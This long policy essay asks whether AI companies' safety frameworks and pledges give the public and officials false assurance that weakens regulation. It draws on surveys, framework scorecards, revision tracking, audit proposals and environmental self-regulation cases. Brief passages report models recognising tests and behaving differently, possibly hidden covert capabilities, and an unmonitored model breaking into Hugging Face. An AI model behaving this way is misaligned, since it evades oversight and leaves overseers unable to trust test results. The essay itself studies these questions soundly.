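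These results suggest that the public may not firmly reject self-regulation. By the study's estimates, people chose a national safety rule written by companies about 53% of the time, and a national innovation rule written by governments about 44% of the time. A rule's aim affected their choices about four times as much as who wrote it. A company that persuades people its own rules put safety first might therefore satisfy many who say they would rather have the government in charge. However, the experiment did not cover catastrophic risk, where people may insist more on public authority.

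### People who trust the companies

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trust AI companies want fewer restrictions, as we would expect if false assurance reduces support for regulation. The data come from a survey of 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023, which measured trust with three questions: how far people trusted the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. The last two come close to measuring excess belief, since nobody had good evidence in 2023 that companies could control every future version.

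The study compared this trust with support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. It adjusted for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government and in AI itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, people whose trust in the companies was about 30 points higher (one standard deviation) were about 7 points lower in support for a slowdown (0.27 standard deviations) and about 3 points lower in support for bans (0.11 standard deviations).

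Bullock and colleagues then added perceived risk from AI to the model. The coefficient for a slowdown shrank from −0.27 to −0.14, and the coefficient for bans changed from −0.11 to a statistically insignificant 0.05. False assurance would produce this pattern, because trust would make AI seem less dangerous and so reduce demand for rules. But the same figures would appear if the causation ran the other way, because people who already think AI is harmless have little reason to distrust its makers or restrict them. Bullock and colleagues say their data could not establish causes and call for experiments.

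Even if trust lowers support for restrictions, that trust may come from something other than safety work. The survey had no questions about what people knew of the companies' safety efforts. It also ended about two months before Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, so safety frameworks can't explain the trust it measured. People may have trusted the companies because they liked ChatGPT or thought well of business in general. If the association were entirely causal, a safety announcement that raised average trust by 5 points out of 100 would lower support for a slowdown by a little over 1 point.

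The seven-country study held perceived risk constant and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. People with high trust were 0.13 points more supportive than people with low trust on a seven-point scale, and the data nearly rule out a negative effect. This seems to contradict the result above, but if visible safety work reduces support for regulation by making AI seem less dangerous, holding perceived risk constant removes that effect from the estimate. The study should therefore be compared with the smaller coefficients in Bullock and colleagues' second model, one of which was close to zero.

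Lundgren and Tallberg also measured a different outcome. They asked whether AI "requires regulation", and a person who trusts the companies can easily agree with that while opposing a slowdown. So their result is weaker evidence of low sensitivity than it first appears, at least for the strict laws that critics fear losing.

### Distrust can block rules too

Low trust in AI companies can hinder regulation. In mid-September, four leading US labs endorsed a possible pause in AI development, and critics attacked the idea almost at once. Olson (2026), in the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, attributes much of the resistance to distrust of the companies and of safety advocates from within them. Some Trump administration officials dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. One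 prominent investor thought Amodei was sincere but noted that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business.

Sceptics also questioned Anthropic's suggestion of METR as a possible outside evaluator, pointing to the financial and personal ties between the two. Olson concludes that distrust of the companies makes swift oversight unlikely. This is a journalist's political judgement, not a measurement, but it reverses the usual worry about false assurance. If officials reject a rule because AI companies support it, more trust in the labs' safety staff would make the rule more likely to pass.

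Losing a rule to such suspicion should not count as false assurance, because nobody involved is too confident in the labs. But since rules can be lost this way, an estimator can't assume that every gain in trust is bad for regulation. Distrust of the companies seems compatible with support for rules among ordinary voters, but among officials and business leaders it may turn into distrust of any rule the companies favour.

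### Support without urgency

A large majority for regulation may have little political effect if few people feel strongly about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among the 7% who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% agreed. But when respondents judged whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, they answered "about the same" most often for AI regulation, at 24%. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue cannot easily reward either for acting on it.

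Agreeing with a pollster also takes no effort. A mildly reassured voter might still support a law but no longer phone a senator about it, give money to a campaign or change their vote over it. False assurance could therefore do harm by making AI a lower priority for people without changing the headline figures for support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, so its low priority may not last. Pollsters could track the problem by asking people to rank AI regulation against other issues and to say whether they would vote for a candidate who opposed it.

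### Legislators and their staff

Polls of voters are weak evidence of what legislators believe, and recent surveys of legislators are scarce. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll in March that 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered. Most used AI in their legislative work, but there was still confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked legislators or their staff how much they trust AI companies' safety work.

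According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, the share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, which does not suggest growing complacency. But 52% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, against 30% who did. Officials who feel uninformed have to rely on someone else's judgement, and AI companies are among the few sources of detailed information about the most capable models.

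In their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points stronger, and its preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. If legislators resemble this group, they may not find self-regulation very appealing, but they may be more willing than voters to trade safety for innovation. A strict bill could then fail even if nobody had been falsely reassured.

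### A survey that could detect a large effect

One-off polls can't separate the effect of safety work from other things that change people's minds. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that opinion of AI went from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in early October. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% still thought AI was developing too fast. If a company had published a new framework in late September, a careless reader of the Navigator poll might have credited the framework with the change.

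A panel survey, which questions the same people several times, could do much better if the researchers decided at random who heard what. Everyone would first rate the risk from AI and their support for a strict law, such as the compulsory waiting period that Amodei proposed. The researchers would then describe a real company's current safety pledge to some of them. Once the company weakened the pledge, they would run a third survey:

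| Group | Before the second survey | Before the third survey |
|---|---|---|
| No news | Reads nothing | Reads nothing |
| Pledge only | Reads about the pledge | Reads nothing |
| Pledge, then reversal | Reads about the pledge | Learns that the company has weakened it |
| Both at once | Reads nothing | Learns of the pledge and its weakening together |

The results would strongly support the critics if perceived risk and support for the law clearly fell among people who read about the pledge, then recovered among those who learned it had been weakened. People who heard only about the pledge should stay reassured. The experiment includes a group that heard both at once because a broken promise may alarm people by itself. If that group ends up more worried than people who read nothing, the researchers should subtract the difference from the recovery.

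The recovery in support for the law would be more informative than the original fall. When people first read about a pledge, some of their new confidence is warranted. After the company weakens the pledge, any confidence that still depends on the abandoned part is false assurance, even if it was reasonable before. If support for the law returns when people learn about the change, false assurance had been suppressing that support. The researchers would have to wait for a company to weaken its policy, but companies revise these policies so often that the wait might not be long.

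The more voters hear about such pledges, the smaller the fall in support that would be alarming. If a pledge reached 69% of adults, as the labs' call for a slowdown did, support for a law would have to fall by about 9 points among those who heard of the pledge to produce the worked example's 6-point drop across all voters. If it reached only 20%, support would have to fall by 30 points in that group, more than the environmental experiments found even among activists. If support in the panel fell by only 1 or 2 points, or perceived risk fell but support for the law did not change, that would be good evidence that false assurance does little harm through its effect on voters.

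## Studies of how much confidence published safety work supports

Trust in an AI company is false assurance only where it goes beyond the evidence, so the size of the problem depends on how much confidence the published work deserves. Researchers have mostly studied this by reading safety frameworks and working out what each company has committed to do. They have found vague promises, wide discretion for executives, and many changes that companies never pointed out. Evidence about what companies do in practice is scarcer and more mixed.

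### What the frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion asks whether the company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it never mentioned the subject, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

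Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
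| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The frameworks were strongest on decision-making, where ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. They were much weaker on showing that those decisions would be good. No company scored above 25% for evidence that its safeguards against misuse would be sufficient, and nine scored 10% or less on measures against losing control of a model. All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

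The researchers scored whether a document described a process, not whether the process was any good, and they chose a deliberately ambitious standard. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't measure how safe the company is. A company may also do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on it. The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

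One of the assessors, Campos, criticized Anthropic's first policy in 2023, and the criteria come from Campos's earlier work. The assessors' organization, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which finished third. They disclose this, and they published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for bias. Most of these companies do have a defined way of deciding about releases, but an official who thinks their frameworks offer the kind of assurance that aviation regulators demand is clearly mistaken.

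### How much an executive can override

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the provisions of a single framework by how strongly they compel action. The weakest provisions allow an action, stronger ones encourage or request it, and the strongest demand it, leaving no way around it. They found provisions that request safety measures but none that demand them.

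OpenAI's chief executive appoints the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations, and can make decisions without it. A committee of the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

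The paper's title is stronger than its analysis supports. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is physically only a PDF file, but the same is true of any voluntary policy, so hardly any could pass their test. They also complain that OpenAI prioritizes only three of the 24 kinds of risk in a catalogue maintained by MIT researchers. Many of the others, such as toxic content and lower job quality, are outside the purpose of a framework for catastrophic risk. They also say that Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-leads the board's safety committee, citing the May 2024 announcement of its creation, but he left the committee that September.

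These criticisms don't undermine their main point about discretion. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory group and 90% for its board committee. Those scores are compatible with that point, because OpenAI describes in detail who will review a dangerous model but leaves the decision to the chief executive unless the board steps in. An outsider can be fairly confident that experts will make a recommendation, but should be less confident that the company will follow it. The promise to halt development at the Critical threshold has the same weakness. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but using discretion that the framework allows is not a violation.

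### Changes that readers miss

Few people reread a whole framework when a company revises it, so most depend on the company's summary of the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much these summaries leave out. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's summary would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

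Companies had published accounts of eight of the revisions, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts properly identified 36% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but did not make clear how it had changed. They left out the remaining 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

The accounts also made the revisions look better than they were. Companies failed to properly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Most of this gap comes from vague descriptions, since companies left out the two kinds of change entirely at about the same rate. Google DeepMind had the most lopsided record. Across two revisions, it properly identified 11 of 17 strengthened commitments and none of the 23 weakened ones. One of its thresholds had referred to AI research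 speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Google DeepMind removed the number and the dates, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it can exaggerate how much the frameworks weakened overall. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, slightly less than half of all the changes were for the worse. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another.

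The 30% figure for complete omissions is more reliable than the 64% figure that combines omissions with vague mentions. Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a small sample, they agreed with Zhu 94% of the time about which changes the companies had left out, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate vague mentions from clear ones. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write these summaries may simply prefer to describe what is new.

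An omission creates false assurance only in people who were relying on the old wording, so a legislator who never heard of Google DeepMind's threshold is not misled by its omission. The people most at risk are the analysts, journalists and regulators who once read a framework carefully and still describe it from memory. Published scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy a score of 34%, but the rewrite that followed made 86 material changes, so that score does not apply to the current policy.

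### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise in any framework weakened in two steps, and Anthropic explained only the later one.

| Version | If the required safeguards were not ready | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause scaling, delay releases, or both | Original promise |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and two executives could approve interim measures | Did not mention this change |
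| 3.0, February 2026 | It no longer commits to pausing alone | Explained at length |

Version 2.0 required the interim measures to provide the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards, so it was not necessarily much less safe. But outsiders can check whether a company has paused far more easily than whether its interim measures are good enough. Some narrower commitments to pause remained until version 3.0, as did a commitment to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) in some circumstances.

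Anthropic justified version 3.0 partly by what rivals might do. It also said that it wanted to admit the difficulties before its models reached the higher danger levels, and to make promises that were "difficult but still achievable". A promise that a company can keep deserves more confidence than one it can't. But the promise to pause even if rivals didn't was valuable because it would apply when pausing was expensive, and Anthropic removed it before that situation arose. Anyone who had treated it as a firm constraint was too confident in it even before its removal.

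Stelling and colleagues praise the openness of this revision and contrast it with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Zhu found that Anthropic's account, at more than 14,000 words, left out 27 of the 86 material changes, including the end of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Both assessments are fair. Anthropic was candid about the change that mattered most, and missing the other 27 would probably leave a reader only slightly overconfident.

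Publishing a marked-up copy of the policy would be an easy remedy. Anthropic has done this for five other revisions, but not for this one, the largest. Zhu examined one of the five, the change from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two of them unclear. Readers can't tell from a marked-up copy which changes matter, so Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

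### What companies do in practice

Reading a framework closely cannot establish whether the company follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. Outsiders have done little to check compliance, because most frameworks are recent, companies release little information, and there is no standard audit. The report also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The report is not fully independent of the scores above, since Malcolm Murray helped to produce both.

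Bengio and colleagues also describe frameworks having an effect. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had said in advance that they would respond to such results. The safeguards gave some protection, but attempts to get around safeguards still work fairly often, though less often than before.

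In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Holding back a finished model costs money, so this is stronger evidence of caution than any statement in a framework. Alignment is not one of the three areas in which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, so someone who studied only those thresholds would have expected less caution than the company showed. But the public can't see how many other models came close to failing, or whether OpenAI would make the same choice if a rival were ahead.

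A lab that is candid about its safety work can help readers match their confidence to the evidence. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and in the August report it admitted that it may have underestimated its models' covert capabilities. This matters because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may then behave differently, so a reassuring test result is evidence of safety but not proof. However, the version of the August report that Amodei (2026) links to in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has redactions, so the public still has to take some of the argument on trust.

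That essay is an example of a company lowering expectations. Amodei mainly argued that investing in safety was no longer enough to fully address the risks, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. A reader would have to ignore this argument to conclude that Anthropic had everything under control.

### The training delay

Even an honest announcement can make people think a company has done more than it has. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay by six weeks or more. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

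The AI Futures Project's estimate of a gain of only 2 to 3 days is consistent with this. A six-week delay in training is a large sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it gives everyone else very little extra time to prepare. A legislator who assumed the delay gave them six more weeks to pass a law would overestimate the benefit by a factor of 14 to 21.

That estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the extra weeks, which it meant to spend mainly on aligning the model and securing its weights. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier, temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted pacing that outsiders could verify, and said that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative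 controls.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait drew a harsher response. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the details, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Gould and Bostock were more measured but also disappointed. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but they estimated that even the proposed 60-day rule would gain only about four months.

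Anthropic did describe the 14-day wait as an experiment and a "first small step", so readers of the essay had a reasonable idea of its scale. The estimates of time gained come from models of how AI will speed up its own development. Nobody can yet check these models against events, so the estimates are a better guide to the rough size of the effect than to the exact number of days.

### What outside audits could add

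An auditor with access to a company's systems could tell whether its security has improved, but outsiders reading an essay can't. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check companies' safety claims using non-public information, such as training records, internal documents and interviews with staff. They argue that publishing more wouldn't be enough to verify these claims, because some details have to stay secret and others take an expert to interpret.

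One paper on auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best anyone does now, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the earliest examples. At the second level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more and look at the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

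An audit could correct both too much and too little trust in a company. An auditor could report whether GPT-6.1 Astra was typical of how OpenAI treats a model that fails its tests. If it was, the public would have good reason to trust the company more. Auditors could also have found that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, which readers could not have learned from the company's framework.

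A narrow audit could reassure people too much. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Suppose an official puts the chance that a company would catch a dangerous model at 50%, then raises it to 75% on hearing that the company passed its audit. If the audit covered only whether procedures were followed, it might justify a rise to just 55%. An accurate audit would then have produced 5 points of warranted assurance and 20 points of false assurance.

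Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". Many people believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may depend on their clients for money, as happened before Enron collapsed, and that findings can go out of date within weeks when a company changes its model. They want every audit report to state its scope and level of assurance, and to expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.

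Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI models and could gain from wider auditing. Their proposals include some safeguards against this conflict of interest, such as an official body to oversee auditors and public disclosure of who pays them.

### How to measure excess belief

Nobody seems to have asked officials what they think the frameworks guarantee and compared their answers with the text. This would be a fairly direct way to measure excess belief, and it would take only a short quiz:

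| Statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can block the release of a model. | False |
| A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the chief executive to release a model. | True |
| Anthropic has promised to pause if its safeguards are not ready, whatever its rivals do. | False since February 2026 |
| Anthropic has promised to publish regular reports on the risks from its models. | True |

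About half the statements in the quiz should describe real commitments. If every statement were false, a cynic who always answered "false" would get a perfect score, and the quiz would detect too much trust in the companies but not too little. If 40% of officials believed in guarantees that don't exist and 15% denied real ones, false assurance would be the more common error by 25 percentage points. The researchers should offer "not sure" as an answer, since many officials will never have read a framework. They should also agree the correct answers with both the companies and their critics beforehand, and check them against the versions of the frameworks in force on the day of the quiz.

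Wrong answers alone don't prove that an official is too confident, since someone might misremember Anthropic's policy and still think AI companies are reckless. So the researchers should also ask, before the quiz, whether the leading companies have the danger under control. They would then show the correct answers to half the officials, chosen at random, and ask everyone the question again. If 45% say yes at the start, and this falls to 33% among those who saw the answers and 44% among those who didn't, then about 11% of officials were confident only because they had misunderstood the frameworks, which is close to the definition of excess belief.

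With 200 officials in each half, the margin of error on that difference would be about 7 points, if the researchers adjusted for officials' first answers and those had a correlation of 0.7 with their second answers. With 400 in each half, it would be about 5 points. The result would still miss officials whose confidence came from a vague sense that safety teams exist and wouldn't change when they learned what the documents say.

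The quiz wording also has to separate what a company has promised from what it is likely to do. An official who expects OpenAI to hold back a model that fails its alignment tests has good evidence for that belief, even though the framework doesn't guarantee it.

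## What governments did after companies made voluntary commitments

Misplaced confidence in AI companies reduces the net benefit of their safety work only if it changes what governments do. Governments have had little more than three years to respond to AI companies' promises, but they have dealt with other industries' promises for much longer. In two environmental cases, officials were clearly more lenient with companies that had volunteered to improve, and in a third they may have been. It is harder to show that the officials misjudged what they got in return.

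### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. It included more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

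King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using pollution records from 1987 to 1996 that covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers, and afterwards they improved no faster than non-members. They may have improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so an official who looked only at the total could easily have given the programme too much credit.

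Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) re-examined Responsible Care using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive, though they also cite research finding that other programmes worked well.

Anyone who trusted a chemical company more because it belonged to Responsible Care was probably wrong to do so. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen", since a shared standard makes good and bad companies look alike, but they did not test whether it led to weaker regulation. In November 1990, barely a year after the programme began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cover 189 toxic air pollutants and require plants to plan for accidental releases. The programme did not prevent a major law, though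 Congress might have passed a stricter one without it.

Self-regulation in the nuclear industry seems to have worked better. The industry's self-regulation body reviewed plants and could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. If the same is true of AI, false assurance could do harm that the formula for the deduction omits. If it led a government to stop threatening regulation, a possible law would be lost, and companies' voluntary safety work might also get worse, which would lower the gross benefit.

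### Germany's climate declaration

German industry explicitly offered its government a voluntary climate commitment in place of a tax and regulation. According to the European Environment Agency's *Declaration by German Industry and Trade on Global Warming Prevention*, the two sides began discussing a voluntary agreement in 1990 but made little progress. In December 1994, a few months before an international climate conference in Berlin, the government threatened industry with a carbon and energy tax and a requirement to use waste heat. Fifteen industry associations published their declaration the following March. They promised to reduce carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by "up to 20%" between 1987 and 2005, and in return they expected the government to drop both measures.

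The commitments required little of industry. Cement makers, for instance, had promised to cut energy use per tonne by 20% from 1987 levels, and had already cut it by 15% by 1994. Some participants told the agency that associations had deliberately chosen targets they could easily meet. The 1995 text included no monitoring, and because the target was "up to 20%", an industry that cut nothing would technically have complied. After public criticism, the associations issued a better version in 1996, with an independent research institute to verify the results. However, *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection* (Kübler, 1998) found that industry had already met most of its new commitments for 2005 before signing them.

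*Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, by Böhringer and Frondel, explains how a voluntary pledge could mislead a government. To judge a pledge, an official has to estimate what companies would have done without it, and the companies know far more about this than the official does. Böhringer and Frondel compared the cement industry's fuel use with its earlier trend and found no significant improvement. The industry could present business as usual as a real effort and use it to delay or avoid regulation.

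It is fairly certain that the declaration helped to delay regulation. In the second update, from November 2000, the government agreed to "postpone regulatory measures" in return for larger cuts, according to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*. Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements also led several other developed countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

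It is much less certain that false assurance was responsible. Critics pointed out in 1995 that industry would probably meet its target without doing anything extra, so ministers could have learned how little they were getting. They may have accepted a weak pledge because they didn't want to burden companies already facing high energy costs and the taxes that paid for German reunification. Industry was also lobbying hard. *Joint Statement by Keidanren / BDI* (1995), from the main Japanese and German business federations, argued that an energy tax would cost far more than its ecological benefits justified, and recommended voluntary agreements.

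The delay lasted about four years. In April 1999, Germany raised its taxes on motor and heating fuels and introduced one on electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ecological Tax Reform*. ZEW's *Ecological Tax Reform* reports that the Social Democrats and the Greens had agreed on the reform in coalition talks. The reform therefore came from a change of government, after four years of criticism had failed to produce it. The pledge still had some influence, since the government promised in 2000 to take industry's contribution into account in the new tax.

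### Fewer inspections for volunteers

A government can also relax by enforcing existing laws less strictly. In 1991, under its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Nobody could enforce the targets. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. It said that joining would not affect how strictly it enforced the law.

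Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. They estimated that by the end of the period, membership in a voluntary pollution-reduction program had reduced inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model. They also estimated that membership made enforcement action 44% less likely. These estimates account for each plant's recent pollution, so regulators seem to have responded to membership itself as well as to cleaner plants.

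Innes and Sam think regulators were quietly rewarding companies that volunteered. Companies with a history of inspections and penalties were more likely to join, as we would expect if they hoped for gentler treatment. The public may also have benefited, because Innes and Sam credit the programme with cutting members' emissions by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in its first year. Other researchers have argued that this benefit disappears after accounting for changes that affected all companies over those years.

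This is the best statistical evidence in the three cases that governments relax when companies volunteer, though companies chose whether to join and the researchers could only partly correct for that. It doesn't show whether inspectors were falsely assured, because they may have knowingly offered fewer inspections in exchange for less pollution. Researchers could test for false assurance by looking at companies that joined and then failed to cut their pollution. If inspectors relaxed just as much about those companies, they were probably treating membership as proof of lower pollution.

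AI regulators may face the same temptation. Where a state has a law on safety frameworks, officials have to decide which companies to investigate, and a company with a long, careful risk report is an obvious one to leave until last. The deduction for false assurance should include any loss of enforcement that the report didn't justify.

### What each account predicts for AI

Critics who worry about false assurance expect governments to treat companies' promises as a substitute for binding rules. Supporters of the template account expect governments to turn the promises into law. Most of the main events also have other plausible causes:

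| Event | If false assurance is strong | If company work serves as a template | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Officials see no need for rules | Officials make the promises compulsory | ChatGPT's release; change of president |
| California and New York laws, 2025 | No law, or a weaker one | Laws copy company frameworks | Lobbying; defeat of an earlier bill; federal pressure on states |
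| Order on access to models, June 2026 | Officials trust labs to cooperate voluntarily | Officials build on the labs' own testing | Competition with China; dislike of regulation |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic models, June 2026 | Officials leave a safety-minded lab alone | No clear prediction | National security; politics |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Pressure for a law falls | The accord becomes binding | Elections; party splits; safety incidents |
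| Deadlines for auditors and controls, December 2026 and January 2027 | Officials treat meeting them as proof of safety | The controls become legal standards | A wish to show progress |

### From White House promises to state laws

The government still acted after leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Three months later, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This fits the template account. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but party politics explains the revocation better than reassurance from the commitments does.

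California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that it could give the public false security about AI because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He was applying the false-assurance argument to a law instead of to companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, explain material changes to it within 30 days, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

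SB 53 is the clearest case of legislators citing company safety work as a reason to act. In the law's findings, they noted that publishing frameworks was already standard practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that reporting should be compulsory. Karnofsky and Christiano had hoped for roughly this in 2023. Requiring developers to explain changes to their frameworks should also reduce the false assurance that unannounced revisions can cause.

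New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The industry had lobbied against the original bill, and Trump was putting pressure on the states. Mollenkamp reports in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* that Trump ordered federal agencies that same month to sue states whose AI laws were too burdensome and to limit some of their funding. Critics could see the weaker law as a case of voluntary commitments displacing stronger regulation, since it resembles what companies already do, but the lobbying and federal pressure could also explain the changes.

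The two laws are good evidence that frameworks can serve as a template, at least for modest rules, but weaker evidence that frameworks increased total regulation. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and SB 53 requires neither. If frameworks had helped to defeat SB 1047, California would have traded a strong law for a weak one. But SB 1047's opponents mostly doubted the danger, so SB 53 was probably a gain over having no law.

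### The June order and the forced withdrawal

Federal policy in 2026 began with a voluntary scheme. In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to create a licensing requirement. Semafor reported that the unexpected order complicated negotiations in Congress on an AI bill, and that Senator Mike Rounds asked for a few days to repair them.

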